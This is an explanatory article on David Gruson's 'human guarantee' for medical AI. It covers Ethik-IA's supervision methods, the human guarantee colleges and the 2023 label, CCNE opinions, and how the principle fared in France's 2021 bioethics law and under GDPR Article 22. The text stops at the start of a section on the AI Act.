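# David Gruson and the "human guarantee" for medical AI

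## Who is David Gruson, and why does he prefer regulation to prohibition?

David Gruson (born 1979) is a French health administrator and specialist in health law. In 2017 he founded Ethik-IA, an initiative that develops methods for supervising artificial intelligence in medicine. Its central idea is the *garantie humaine*, or human guarantee, under which doctors and hospitals may use medical AI only with human supervision. They place this supervision at critical points rather than at every step. Gruson calls the wider programme *régulation positive*, or positive regulation. It combines light legislation with practical quality tools and is meant to control AI's risks without blocking its use.

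The AI he has in mind is mostly diagnostic decision support. This software uses a patient's data, often an image, to propose a diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, who still has to decide. For instance, a program trained on many earlier scans to recognise a disease looks for signs of it in a new scan. Gruson told French deputies in October 2018 that these tools were concentrated in radiology, dermatology, ophthalmology and parts of cancer medicine, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 38* (2018).

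### A hospital director in the bioethics debate

Gruson came to AI from hospital management and government. He graduated from Sciences Po and the national school of public health, holds a doctorate in health law and attended ENA, the school for France's senior civil servants, according to *David Gruson, 36 ans, futur délégué général de la FHF* in Le Quotidien du Médecin. He began in the Paris public hospitals, served at the Cour des comptes (the state audit court) from 2006 to 2010, and then advised Prime Minister François Fillon on health, disability and long-term care. In April 2012 he became director general of the university hospital of La Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean. A career timeline in Le Quotidien du Médecin dates his time there from 2011 to 2015, but the biography published by the national ethics committee, the CCNE, gives 2012 to 2016, which fits the April start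 better.

He next ran the Fédération hospitalière de France, the federation of public hospitals, until 2017. He returned to the health sector with Ethik-IA, taking a position that Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Intelligence artificielle et santé, les propositions d'Ethik-IA* describes as somewhere between full deregulation and excessive precaution. He also taught at the health chair of Sciences Po and at the Paris-Descartes medical faculty.

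In mid-July 2019 he joined Jouve, a French digital company with its own data centres, and directed its health programme. The company later became Luminess. In *Pilotage par les données et l'IA en santé*, Gruson (2022) still signed as its health programme director and as cofounder of Ethik-IA. According to the timeline in Le Quotidien du Médecin, he returned to the Cour des comptes in January 2023 as *conseiller maître*, a senior rank.

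Seven weeks after joining Jouve, Gruson told deputies that every tightening of the bioethics bill would reduce innovation, a position that suited his employer. He disclosed the job early in his testimony (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 30*, 2019), and he had held the same view before Jouve hired him.

The bill was part of the French Parliament's periodic revision of its bioethics law, meant to keep up with medicine in fields such as genetics and assisted reproduction. The law then in force dated from 2011, and this revision was the first to address AI. Gruson thought revising the law every seven years was far too slow for AI, and he asked for a yearly review of how the human guarantee worked in practice.

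Three public bodies recur in his arguments:

- The CCNE, the national advisory ethics committee for the life sciences and health, publishes opinions before each revision. It advises and does not make rules. Gruson and the computer scientist Claude Kirchner led the working group behind much of the digital section of its Opinion 129 of September 2018, so when he cites that opinion in support he is partly citing himself.
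- The CNPEN, a pilot committee for digital ethics, works alongside the CCNE. The two issued a joint opinion on AI in medical diagnosis in 2023.
- The HAS, the health authority, assesses health products and recommends good practice to professionals. Gruson wanted most of the practical regulation to happen there.

### Three levels of risk

In the October 2018 hearing, Gruson arranged the ethical risks as a pyramid, in decreasing order of importance, with what most people fear from medical AI last.

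He ranked the harm from too little innovation highest. He said France had taken ten years to get from a legal framework for telemedicine to a way of paying for it. His main example was chronic kidney failure. French rules paid too much for dialysis in specialised centres relative to home dialysis and transplants, which often suited patients better, medically and in daily life. Dialysis in a centre takes three sessions a week, which directly affects patients' work and family life. Gruson and Renaloo, a kidney patients' association, had raised the alarm together. He proposed a technically modest remedy, which was to compare, area by area, how many people have the disease with how many get home dialysis or a transplant, and so find the places where something blocks access to better care.

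The next risk he listed was that strict French rules would push patients and doctors towards tools from abroad. His example was diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that he said affects half of people with type 2 diabetes. The American regulator, the FDA, had authorised an image-recognition algorithm for it in April 2018. Gruson imagined a patient whose family doctor suspects the disease and refers him to an ophthalmologist. The patient declines, asks for the image of his retina, and emails it to the American company behind the algorithm. France then has no ethical control over the tool. Access also depends on what the patient can afford, which Gruson saw as a threat to the solidarity on which French social security rests.

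The risks within AI itself formed the bottom level, and he divided them further. One is that doctors will delegate their decisions to the algorithm. If it proposes a treatment with 99 per cent certainty, based on hundreds of thousands of cases, the doctor may turn into a *presse-bouton*, someone who merely presses the button. The doctor would still have the legal power to decide, but would approve the algorithm's proposals out of habit.

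Patients face a similar erosion of consent. Gruson compared it with Netflix, whose recommendations are good enough that he rarely looks beyond them, though he could. Likewise, a patient is free to refuse a recommendation with near-perfect odds but is unlikely to do so. To help patients, he proposed a greater role for the *personne de confiance*, a trusted person whom French law already lets a patient name, and consent in stages, sought in advance for several possible courses of treatment.

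The remaining risk is that the system sacrifices the individual to the collective interest. Gruson said that machine learning discards outlying data, which in medicine represent patients. He gave the example of a system that might stop offering a very expensive therapy to dying patients because the money does more good elsewhere. His account of the technology is loose, since most training methods do not simply delete unusual cases, but a model that performs well on average can still do badly on rare patients. Withholding an expensive therapy is a separate problem because it depends on the goal that people set for the system, and even a perfectly accurate model could do it.

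Gruson worried most about these risks in combination. A tool might improve care so much that everyone was satisfied, so nobody noticed the ethical losses as they happened.

He also took the subject to a wider public. In June 2018, Hospitalia announced his novel *S.A.R.R.A., une intelligence artificielle* as the first bioethics thriller about AI. When he spoke to deputies four months later, he warned of the quieter loss of judgement just described rather than the standard science-fiction theme of machines dominating people. His essay *La Machine, le Médecin et Moi*, also from 2018, argues for positive regulation. A 2019 book, *La révolution du pilotage des données de santé*, covers the legal, ethical and management questions around health data. The deputy Pierre-Alain Raphan cited it at the 2019 hearing for its attention to geopolitics.

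### The case for positive regulation

No deputy at either hearing proposed to ban medical AI. The prohibition that Gruson argued against was an indirect one, in which rules pile up until French developers and hospitals give up. His case comes down to five steps:

1. Delay in using data and AI already harms patients, and anyone can observe this.
2. The harms of AI itself are real in principle but so far only potential.
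3. Strict national rules do not stop people using AI. They move the use to tools that France cannot control.
4. Existing law already covers most of the damage that AI might do.
5. Parliament should therefore add very little and leave the rest to good practice, which professionals can revise quickly.

In *Ethics and artificial intelligence in healthcare, towards positive regulation*, Gruson (2019) wanted two additions to the law. It should require doctors to tell patients beforehand when they use an algorithm, and it should state the principle of a human guarantee. He thought everything else was possible without changing the law. He wanted the principle stated in general terms so that people working in hospitals could decide how to apply it.

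Gruson based part of his argument on existing law. European data protection rules had just come into force. In December 2017 the EU's Court of Justice had treated software that helps doctors prescribe as a medical device, and Gruson inferred that diagnostic algorithms fall under the same regime. For compensation he relied on two old rules. If an algorithm causes damage in ordinary use, the user is liable, whether a doctor in private practice or a hospital. If the algorithm malfunctions, the producer is liable under a 1998 law on defective products, which transposed a 1985 European directive.

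Real cases are likely to be less tidy than this. Doctors owe their patients proper care but do not guarantee a result, as the deputy Brahim Hammouche remarked in 2019. A doctor who reasonably followed a wrong recommendation may not be at fault. It can also be hard to tell a malfunction from an ordinary error in software that is usually right.

Gruson did see one gap in the 1998 law, which excuses a producer for a "development risk", meaning a defect that nobody could have detected with the science available when the product went on sale. An algorithm that keeps learning may drift so far from its original version that its producer can use this excuse, and the victim gets nothing. Gruson wanted a European no-fault compensation system to close the gap. He advised France against acting alone because no such damage had yet occurred and because a purely French scheme would handicap French developers.

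He also opposed forcing developers to publish their source code. A company that has spent millions on a diagnostic algorithm would lose its investment, he argued, and a less scrupulous competitor would take the code. Patients would gain nothing, since they cannot read it. He distinguished technical control, in which the producer checks the device and its code before sale and regularly afterwards, from quality control, in which users check that the data are sound and that the algorithm still works well on their patients. In 2019 he added a comparison with his car, saying that he does not know how it works but can tell when it isn't working.

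The comparison fails in an important way, because a driver notices when a car breaks down, whereas nobody may notice a missed tumour until the patient falls ill. The other two witnesses at that hearing were more worried about opacity. Serge Uzan, vice-president of the national medical council, warned that algorithms are sometimes riddled with bias and that most doctors could not explain them to patients. Kirchner called work on transparency fundamental and wanted to know who builds an algorithm, who maintains it and how others can audit it. Gruson could accept all of that, because an auditor can examine code in confidence. His objection is valid against publishing the code, but it leaves open how much outsiders should be able to inspect.

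Gruson opposed a new regulator for algorithms mainly because of the delay. He told deputies in 2018 that such a body would be too general, and that taking even six months to set it up could do France irreparable harm. The second claim is hard to believe, since he had just described a ten-year delay in telemedicine. His better argument was that the HAS already had medical expertise. He did not reject outside control altogether. The last of the five "keys" that Ethik-IA published in February 2018 calls for independent external supervision by an authority that also carries out regular evaluations.

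### Are the harms of AI still theoretical?

Much of Gruson's argument depends on the claim that delay does actual harm while the harms of AI remain, in his 2018 phrase, "simples potentialités" (mere possibilities). The comparison was uneven from the start, because in 2018 hospitals had used diagnostic algorithms too little for much harm to appear. His best example of harm from delay, dialysis, concerned payment rules and unused statistics, and he conceded that it involved no elaborate AI. It shows that ignoring data can hurt patients, but not that adopting diagnostic algorithms slowly does.

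The evidence for benefits is better now. *IA et Santé* (Heard and Gruson, 2024), a report for the think tank Terra Nova, describes a Danish study of breast cancer screening by Andreas Lauritzen and colleagues. It compared 60,751 women screened before an AI system was introduced with 58,246 screened afterwards. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One senior radiologist read the low-scoring images, and two radiologists read the others with the software's help; previously two had read every image. The reading workload fell by 33.5 per cent. Detected cancers rose from 0.70 to 0.82 per cent of women screened, and false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent. A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the software caused the whole difference, particularly as the Covid pandemic disrupted attendance. But if even part of the gain is real, a country that delays using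 such software is missing cancers it could detect.

The other half of the claim no longer holds. In the same report, Heard and Gruson write that early uses of generative AI in health have shown the possibility of damage to be "not at all theoretical" ("pas du tout théoriques") and likely to grow. They give no individual case there, but they report that some hospitals use image recognition for injuries without a check by a radiologist. This is close to the button-pressing that Gruson presented six years earlier as a future danger.

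By late 2026 French doctors and officials were making similar complaints in public. Gènéthique's *IA en santé* (2026) reports that a union of doctors in private practice attacked the model of the British group Health Hero, saying it reduces the patient to a line of code and the doctor to a signature. This accusation comes from an interested party and includes no data. The medicines agency, the ANSM, carries more weight, and it warned patients in November that health advice from AI can be dangerous (Gènéthique, *Les dangers de l'application des conseils de l'IA en matière de santé*, 2026). *Une IA à la place du médecin ?* (Yophy, 2026) presents a survey in which many French people turn to AI by reflex when they cannot get an appointment, understand a prescription or explain a symptom. Yophy notes that they could easily go from there to choosing their own treatment.

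Gruson partly foresaw this, since his second concern in 2018 was that patients would go around their doctors. But he expected over-regulation to be the cause. The motives in Yophy's account are more ordinary, and lighter rules for French diagnostic software would not have helped anyone get an appointment. Once both delay and use do harm, the argument for light regulation needs an estimate of which does more harm in which kind of use. Gruson's 2018 testimony did not need one because it compared the actual harm of delay with the hypothetical harm of use.

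### What had changed by 2024

In 2018 Gruson mainly asked the state for restraint, but in the 2024 Terra Nova report, he and the think tank's head of health, Mélanie Heard, complained that the state was doing too little. Their ten proposals include a strategic council for AI in health under the health minister, an observatory to track AI's spread, and five care pathways using AI in pilot areas, at a cost of about €300 million over the first two years. They wanted common standards for human control because practice varied so much between hospitals.

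He also came to accept European legislation on AI. In 2018 he told deputies not to give AI a special status among technical innovations. The EU AI Act does so by regulating AI specifically, yet he welcomed it as a major advance in an interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, *David Gruson (Ethik-IA)*, because in his view it recognises the human guarantee. His position changed less than it seems, since he had always preferred European rules to French ones. Heard and Gruson rejected the idea that Europe has over-regulated medical AI. They argued that the United States was converging on similar rules, citing President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and added that a later president could undo it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so that part of their argument has lost its main support.

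His fear of foreign platforms grew. The report predicts that a "Netflix of health AI" might be months away, a non-European service selling subscribers a set of diagnostic algorithms with no doctor involved and no reimbursement. On liability, he and Heard still see no need for a separate legal regime for robots or AI. They look to the revision of the European product liability directive, which covers software, eases the victim's burden of proof and lets member states keep producers liable despite the development-risk defence. They also raise the newer question of whether a doctor could one day be liable for *not* using an AI system that has become standard.

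The report also has a commercial side. In 2018 Gruson said Ethik-IA had been built without any funds. By 2024 it had audited a dental AI system and launched a label for the human guarantee with a partner, and it was helping a Paris hospital organise its supervision. Several of the report's proposals, such as support for compliance platforms and supervisory panels in every hospital, would create more demand for this kind of work. Readers have reason to consider that interest when weighing the proposals.

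French policy in late 2026 has some of the features he asked for. Teston (2026) reports in *IA en santé* that an advisory committee on the use of AI in health has held its first meeting. The committee resembles the proposed strategic council, but this doesn't prove that his proposal influenced it. On 18 November the HAS and the data protection authority, the CNIL, adopted a joint guide to good practice. According to Frapin (2026) in *IA en santé*, the guide creates no new obligations and covers practical questions such as who must validate an AI-written report and whether a user manual is enough to train staff.

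## What does the human guarantee require, and how is it carried out?

Ethik-IA proposed the human guarantee in 2017 during a public consultation on AI, while the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani was preparing a report on the subject for the government. In her master's dissertation, *Le principe de garantie humaine du numérique en santé*, Allouche (2021) traces the idea from the consultation into Villani's report and then into the CCNE's Opinion 129. She thanks Gruson warmly in the dissertation, so her account is a friendly one.

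### Five keys and two opinions

In February 2018 Ethik-IA published five "keys" for regulating AI and robots in health, which Gruson reprinted a year later:

1. Doctors tell patients beforehand that AI will play a part in their care, and they still obtain consent. Vulnerable people get extra protection.
2. People regularly check what the tool proposes, picking some cases deliberately and others at random. Any patient or health professional can also ask for a second human medical opinion, by telemedicine if need be.
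3. Rules become stricter as the health data become more sensitive.
4. Professional ethics still bind staff who use AI or robots. Part of the efficiency gains pays for training and for new kinds of job.
5. An independent outside body examines whether all this happens, and the authority responsible for it regularly studies the effects of AI.

Only the second key bears the name "human guarantee".

The idea then reached the CCNE through Gruson and Kirchner's working group. In Opinion 129, the CCNE asked Parliament to write the principle into law, defining it as human supervision of "toute utilisation du numérique en santé" (any use of digital technology in health). It added that anyone should be able, at any time, to reach a person who could give them all the information about their care.

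This version is broader than Ethik-IA's because it covers every digital tool and every use. It is also weaker in one respect, since someone who can pass on information is not necessarily a doctor who can give a second opinion.

Opinion 130, from May 2019, deals with big data in health. Gruson counts it as a further recognition of the principle. CCNE and CNPEN's joint *Diagnostic Médical et Intelligence Artificielle* (2022), which is the CCNE's Opinion 141, lists it among the earlier works on the concept.

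### What the principle means

Gruson limits supervision to critical points because, as he told deputies in 2019, checking every step would stop developers from improving their software. These points differ from tool to tool, and health professionals, patients and designers are supposed to agree on them. Before the tool enters use, people check, for instance, that the data are medically relevant and that patients consented to their collection. Afterwards, they check that the tool still works on the patients it is used on.

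His most developed example comes from Imagine, an institute for genetic diseases at the Necker hospital in Paris, and shows that a critical point can call for relaxing a rule as well as adding a check. Ethik-IA and Imagine spent six months drafting rules of good practice for AI applied to genomic data. One sensitive operation was linking patients' genomes with their observable traits and symptoms. According to Gruson, French law at the time prevented data managers who were not clinicians from using clinical data in such research. The draft proposed a protected zone where researchers could link the data more easily, in return for stronger computer security.

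The principle is easy to confuse with three other safeguards. The most familiar is having a doctor approve each result. This protects one patient at a time, if the doctor is paying attention, but it reveals little about the tool. A doctor who overrules the software twice in a month has no way to know whether colleagues did the same, so someone has to review many files together to see a pattern.

Explainability means that users can understand how a tool reached its result. Gruson assigned tests of explainability to the period before authorisation. The human guarantee instead compares the tool's proposals with human judgement. Reviewers can find that a tool is wrong without knowing why. A tool can also give a clear explanation of a wrong answer.

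Technical control is the manufacturer's job. As a hospital director, Gruson verified before buying an MRI scanner that the manufacturer had carried out this control and would repeat it. A hospital that verifies this still does not know how well the device serves its own patients, which the human guarantee is meant to assess.

Gruson justified continued supervision mainly by the risk that an algorithm changes as it learns. That risk was less pressing than he implied because, as the CCNE and CNPEN point out, French rules in 2022 allowed only systems that could not keep learning once in use. There is still reason to keep checking, since a fixed program can perform worse when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients.

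### A second opinion by telemedicine

Ethik-IA developed the simpler of its two methods with the Société française de télémédecine, the French telemedicine society. It starts in an ordinary consultation:

1. A doctor examines a patient, and the algorithm proposes a treatment for the case.
2. The doctor, another carer or the patient has doubts about the proposal.
3. The doctor sends the case to a more specialised colleague, who may be far away.
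4. The colleague gives an opinion, and the first doctor reconsiders the proposal and decides.

Medicine already uses second opinions, so human verification requires little that is new. Gruson expected algorithms to make most diagnoses eventually, and he thought French specialists could sell human verification to other countries. National or international standards might require such checks at regular intervals.

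The second step is the difficult one, because a doctor who has become the button-presser that Gruson feared does not ask for another opinion. The patient can ask, but few patients can spot a bad recommendation. It also matters whether the specialist sees the algorithm's answer before forming a view, which Gruson's 2019 article does not specify. The method is useful for doubtful cases, but it does nothing about errors that look convincing unless a standard requires checks even when nobody has doubts.

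### The human guarantee college

The other method is a human guarantee college, which does not depend on anyone having doubts. It brings together doctors, other health professionals and patient representatives, either in one hospital or across an area. Gruson suggested to deputies that a large Paris hospital such as the Pitié-Salpêtrière could set one up once an algorithm was in service.

Every two or three months, the college would re-examine 20 or 30 files in which AI had played a part, or 80 to 180 a year. It would choose some at random and take others from adverse events, which staff would report using agreed criteria such as medical severity or risk factors. For each file, the members would ask what they would have done without the AI. They would also consider whether doctors were delegating too much, whether patients were really consenting, and whether the tool failed to account for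 unusual individuals.

Both routes into the sample are necessary. An unnecessary operation is likely to come to light as an adverse event. If software misses a small tumour, however, nothing visible may happen for a year or more, and only the random draw has a chance of finding it sooner. (Whether 20 or 30 files are enough is a statistical question, taken up later.)

To see how the method could work, suppose a hospital uses software that marks fractures on X-rays. A nine-year-old girl arrives one night with a sore wrist, the software marks a fracture, and the doctor on duty puts her arm in plaster. But the software has mistaken normal growth cartilage for a fracture, an error that the CCNE and CNPEN say is possible in children.

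1. Nobody has complained, so the file reaches the college through the random draw.
2. A radiologist on the college reads the X-ray without the software's mark. She sees no fracture and would not have used plaster.
3. The other members compare her reading with what happened. A patient representative asks whether the parents knew that software had been involved.
4. One error proves little, so the college asks for more wrist X-rays from children. It finds the same mistake in several of them.
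5. The hospital tells its doctors to have a radiologist confirm any fracture that the software marks in a child.
6. The college sends the cases, without names, to the supplier, which discovers that it trained the software on very few children. It can retrain the software or restrict it to adults.
7. The supplier repeats its technical control on the new version. The college includes children's wrists in its next sample.

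At the sixth step, the supplier could make the software less sensitive, so that it marks fewer false fractures but misses more real ones. A college that then checked only for false alarms would wrongly think the problem was solved. The CCNE and CNPEN note that developers usually choose the balance between false alarms and missed fractures, and doctors rarely do.

Gruson's outline covers the selection, the second look and the feedback to the supplier. A hospital would have to work out the rest, and the outline gives a college no power to make a supplier correct anything. The central question is also hard to answer, because without the AI the girl would have seen the same tired doctor at night, not the college's radiologist. If the college compares the software with its own best expert, it may condemn a tool that improves ordinary care. In files from adverse events, the members also know that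 something went wrong, which makes the right decision look more obvious than it was.

### The pilots

Ethik-IA became a company in 2019 to put the method into practice. By early 2023 it had set up eleven pilot "ecosystems", according to French Healthcare's *The Digital Medical Hub of the AP-HP and Ethik IA launch* (2023). They included projects in oral health, radiology, ophthalmology, genomics and pharmacovigilance (monitoring medicines for side effects).

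No results from the pilots appear to be public. Neither French Healthcare nor Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Lancement du premier label européen de conformité en garantie humaine de l'IA* (2023) gives the number of files any college reviewed, the errors it found or the changes a supplier made. It is also unclear how many of the eleven had a college that met regularly. The pilots show that hospitals and companies were willing to try the idea, but not whether it works.

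In 2018 Gruson described a college of doctors, carers and patient representatives, but by 2023 Le Quotidien du Médecin listed suppliers among the college's members. A supplier at the meeting can explain a strange result and start on a correction at once. But the supplier also sells the tool that the college is judging, and the published descriptions include no rule for keeping the supplier out of the verdict.

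There is also little evidence on how practitioners regard the principle. Allouche interviewed seven people, both designers of AI tools and health professionals, and concluded that the principle was necessary but insufficient. It gave doctors a definite role and was a first step towards public trust, but it only partly protected doctors and patients, and it did not settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. Seven interviews cannot represent a profession, though the last finding matches a gap in the method, because a college can establish that an error occurred without deciding who is responsible for it.

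### The 2023 label

On 1 February 2023 Ethik-IA launched a label for the human guarantee with the Digital Medical Hub, a spin-off from AP-HP, the Paris public hospitals. It was meant to cover all the health innovations the hub was developing within AP-HP, and then serve as a model for other hospitals, public and private. Gruson did not expect it to be a burden. He told French Healthcare that most organisations already had some oversight, which they needed to strengthen, formalise and make traceable so that a regulator could audit it. A separate project with AFNOR, the French standards body, began the same month to assess whether tools met the criteria of the coming EU AI Act.

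François Braun, then health minister, welcomed the label. But in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Bientôt un IA Act et une garantie humaine en santé*, the lawyer Cécile Théard-Jallu asked who would check that the human guarantee was applied, and whether this would require a new independent authority.

Ethik-IA had answered her question in 2018 with its fifth key, which called for independent outside supervision. The label does not provide this, because Ethik-IA devised the method, helps organisations apply it and set up the label, while its partner develops the first products that the label was to cover. However, Gruson had also told deputies in 2018 that private organisations could lead much of the work on quality, with the HAS overseeing them. The label is the private part of that plan. He also believed that EU law prevented France from adding its own compulsory certificate to the CE mark, the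 European conformity mark for medical devices. If so, a French label could only be voluntary.

It is unclear what became of the label. Reports from 2023 describe its launch but name no product that had earned it, and no later list of approved or refused products has come to light. The public half of the plan has advanced further. The HAS has added criteria on AI to the sixth cycle of its hospital certification, according to AP-HP's *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (2026). This is closer to the fifth key than the label is, although the HAS is certifying hospitals rather than individual tools.

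### Opinion 141 and Gruson's part in it

The CCNE and CNPEN adopted their joint opinion on medical diagnosis in November 2022 and published it in January 2023. They preferred the term *contrôle humain* (human control) to *garantie humaine* because it matched the draft AI Act, and they explained it as human vigilance. They wanted this control at every stage of care, from deciding to order a test to interpreting the result for a particular patient.

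This is compatible with Gruson's rejection of supervision at every step if "stage" refers to the patient's care and "step" to the workings of the algorithm. A doctor can remain in charge throughout a patient's care while a college inspects the software only occasionally. But the opinion also requires doctors to ignore the system when they judge it necessary, which is more than Gruson's definition requires of them.

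The CCNE and CNPEN call human control indispensable but warn that it will not necessarily remove the uncertainty in a system's results. They ask for studies of how doctors and AI work together, and for clinical trials like those for medicines.

Two of their other recommendations would directly help a college. One is to record the use of AI in the medical report, because otherwise nobody can draw a sample of AI-assisted files. The other is to keep teaching the older diagnostic methods. If that teaching stops, in a generation a college may have no members who can say what they would have done without AI.

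The opinion mentions colleges only briefly, citing a July 2020 CNPEN statement that they could provide human control once AI is in use.

Gruson helped to write the opinion. Its annex names fourteen members of the working group and lists him as "rapporteur CNPEN" and Emmanuel Didier as rapporteur for the CCNE. Gruson is not one of the two people marked as invited guests, so he took part as a CNPEN member. Kirchner was also in the group. The members present at each committee's plenary meeting approved the text unanimously, so it was not Gruson's personal statement. But he also worked for Luminess and Ethik-IA that year, and the label appeared about ten weeks after the vote. The annex lists committee roles but no outside interests. The opinion is therefore good evidence that two national committees accepted human control, but much weaker evidence that anyone independent of Gruson had assessed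 the colleges.

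## How much of it entered French law, the EU AI Act and WHO guidance?

Gruson's principle appears most clearly in non-binding guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO). French law contains some of the practical measures he supported, but not the principle itself. The EU AI Act will require human oversight of most medical AI, although that idea seems to have come mainly from other sources.

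The phrase *garantie humaine* does not appear in the article on AI that Parliament adopted as part of the 2021 bioethics law, but the French press has often said that the law includes the idea. The cardiology edition of Le Quotidien du Médecin wrote that the law enshrines the human guarantee, and the paper's general-practice edition reported during the final debates that the article introduced the notion.

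### Four duties and a missing order

The law dates from 2 August 2021, according to the Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021 relative à la bioéthique* (2021). Its Article 17 added Article L. 4001-3 to the Public Health Code. The final text, in the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi relatif à la bioéthique* (2021), contains four duties:

1. A health professional who decides to use the device for prevention, diagnosis or care makes sure that the patient knows about it. Where relevant, the patient must also learn how the result has been interpreted.
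2. The professionals involved must know that the device is processing data. They must have access to the patient's data and to the results.
3. The designers make sure that users can understand how the algorithm works.
4. The health minister issues an order on the types of device covered and the ways of using them, after consulting the HAS and the CNIL.

The article covers only medical devices whose algorithm learned from massive data. It therefore leaves out software built on hand-written rules, as well as AI that is not a medical device, such as many programs that write up consultations.

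Nothing in this article requires a human to decide on the result. Suppose a hospital lets fracture-detection software read X-rays at night and acts on its answers without a doctor checking them. The hospital would have met its duties under the article if a professional chose to use the software, the patients knew about it, the staff could see the data and the supplier had explained how it works. Other rules would still apply, and the draft HAS and CNIL guide points out that professionals are responsible under ordinary law for how much autonomy they allow a tool.

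The health minister does not appear to have issued the order, more than five years after the law. Other parts of the law were implemented sooner, such as paired organ donation, for which the Assemblée nationale's table of implementing measures lists a decree from December 2021. The first three duties can probably apply without the order, since their wording does not depend on it, but doctors lack an official description of the devices concerned. The government has also not used its power to regulate how doctors use these devices. That power looks broad enough to have covered second readings or human guarantee colleges.

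Gruson had wanted a yearly review, but the law provided for a single evaluation within four years. OPECST, Parliament's office for assessing science and technology, published it in June 2026 as *L’évaluation de l’application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021*, which covers AI in health alongside transplants, assisted reproduction and other subjects.

### How the phrase entered the bill and left it

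The bill passed back and forth between the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, and the Sénat, the upper house. The article on AI, then numbered 11, changed at each stage:

| Version | Role of a health professional | The phrase "human guarantee" | When the patient must learn of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemblée, 2019 | Takes part in adjusting the algorithm's parameters | Absent | With the results |
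| Sénat, early 2020 | Supervises the entry of patient data; no medical decision based solely on an algorithm | Absent | Beforehand |
| Assemblée, summer 2020 | Decides whether to use the algorithm | Absent | Beforehand |
| Sénat, February 2021 | No medical decision based solely on an algorithm | Present | Beforehand |
| Final text, June 2021 | Decides whether to use the device | Absent | Not specified |

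At his hearing on 4 September 2019, Gruson called the original article a good balance and said its duty to inform patients put the human guarantee into practice. The deputy Thibault Bazin replied that the article did not quite have the virtues the witnesses saw in it. Gruson partly conceded this later in the hearing, saying, according to the Assemblée nationale record, that the text reduced the principle "à sa fonctionnalité" (to its function). He suggested that deputies who wanted more protection could put the expression "human guarantee" into the law. An implementing text could then include a request that the government encourage tools for human supervision and report on them to Parliament each year.

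Deputies did not take up the suggestion. Eight days later the rapporteur, the deputy responsible for this part of the bill, proposed a smaller change. *Amendement n° 2322* (Berta, 2019) specified that nobody could adjust an algorithm's parameters for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes without a health professional. Parameters can include how suspicious a shadow on an X-ray must be before the software marks it. The change required a professional to be involved in setting up the tool, but not to judge its answer.

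The Sénat went further in early 2020 by banning medical decisions based solely on an algorithm. The Assemblée's rewrite that summer removed both the ban and the rule on parameters. *Amendement n° 1469* (Berta, 2020) gave as one aim guaranteeing that a health professional validates the results. But its operative text contains no duty to validate anything and requires the professional only to inform the patient. It also requires the algorithm's actions and data to be traceable, but makes nobody responsible for this. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission spéciale* (Berta, Dubost and colleagues, 2021) repeated the claim about validation a year later. Someone who read these explanations rather than the article itself could easily believe that the law required human approval.

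In January 2021 the Sénat's special committee restored the ban because it thought the guarantee deserved to be kept. According to the Sénat report on this stage, the committee also made manufacturers responsible for traceability because it feared the principle would continue to have no effect without someone to carry out the duty.

The committee's chairman, Alain Milon, introduced the phrase itself on 3 February 2021, in an amendment that replaced the traceability rule with a principle of human guarantee. He mainly wanted to remove the rule. He argued that the European regulation on medical devices, due to apply from May, already contained the necessary obligations, and that manufacturers could not technically keep a record of everything doctors did with their algorithms.

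The committee's rapporteur, Olivier Henno, objected that the notion had no definition or legal force, and that traceability was one of the few compromises between the two houses. Another senator, Yves Détraigne, said he had never heard of the principle and asked what it was. The Sénat record contains no answer. The government supported the amendment, and Henno withdrew his opposition and left the choice to the senators, who adopted it.

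The text that the Sénat adopted was a poor version of Gruson's idea. The manufacturer was to apply the principle, "notably" through the conditions for putting the algorithm on the market. This gave manufacturers much of the supervision that Gruson wanted users and patients to carry out. Removing traceability would also have made a college's work harder.

The two houses failed to agree on a joint text, and the bill returned to the Assemblée. Berta (2021), in *Amendement n° 1042*, then rewrote the article again, dropping both the ban and the human guarantee, limiting the article to medical devices, and giving professionals access to the data and results. In their report, Berta and colleagues complain that the Sénat had not defined the human guarantee at all. They list the removal of the ban among the changes but give no reason for it.

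Berta's amendment required the professional to inform the patient beforehand, but the word *préalable* (prior) was later removed at the government's request. The Sénat's *Projet de loi bioéthique* (2021) calls this "fort regrettable" (most regrettable) but does not explain the government's reasons. The same summary records that deputies added the designers' duty of explainability. In the final text, the professional makes sure that the patient "has been informed". That could mean before the device is used, but a doctor who first mentions the device when giving the result can now argue that this is enough. Gruson's 2019 article had asked for two things, the principle itself and prior information, and the change removed the second.

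Few people seem to have paid attention. Le Quotidien du Médecin counted only about ten amendments on AI among the 1,844 for that reading. The bill's provisions on assisted reproduction, above all access for female couples and single women, caused a much larger dispute. The Sénat's committee finally proposed to reject the whole bill without going through its articles, and the Assemblée adopted it on 29 June.

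### What GDPR Article 22 still covers

European law contains a rule similar to the one that deputies removed. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, laws with suitable safeguards, and explicit consent. The rules are stricter for decisions that use health data, which require either the patient's explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law, together with safeguards.

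The deputies Chiche, Bagarry and colleagues (2021) relied on this rule in *Amendement n° 545*, citing Article 22 and Article 47 of the French data protection law to argue that no medical decision should be based solely on automated processing. They also wanted patients to give express consent at every stage. The amendment lapsed, which happens in the Assemblée when deputies have already adopted a conflicting text.

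Berta may have thought the GDPR made the Sénat's ban unnecessary. The GDPR doesn't fully replace the ban, which had no exceptions, because Article 22 allows an automated decision if the patient explicitly agrees.

Neither rule deals easily with Gruson's *presse-bouton*, the doctor who approves whatever the software proposes, because on paper a person has decided. European data protection authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful, not token. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient could try the same argument against a hospital whose doctors never depart from the software's answers, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept it for a diagnosis.

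Most medical AI falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a doctor actually considers the result. The article also doesn't require anyone to review a sample of cases to check whether the tool is working.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

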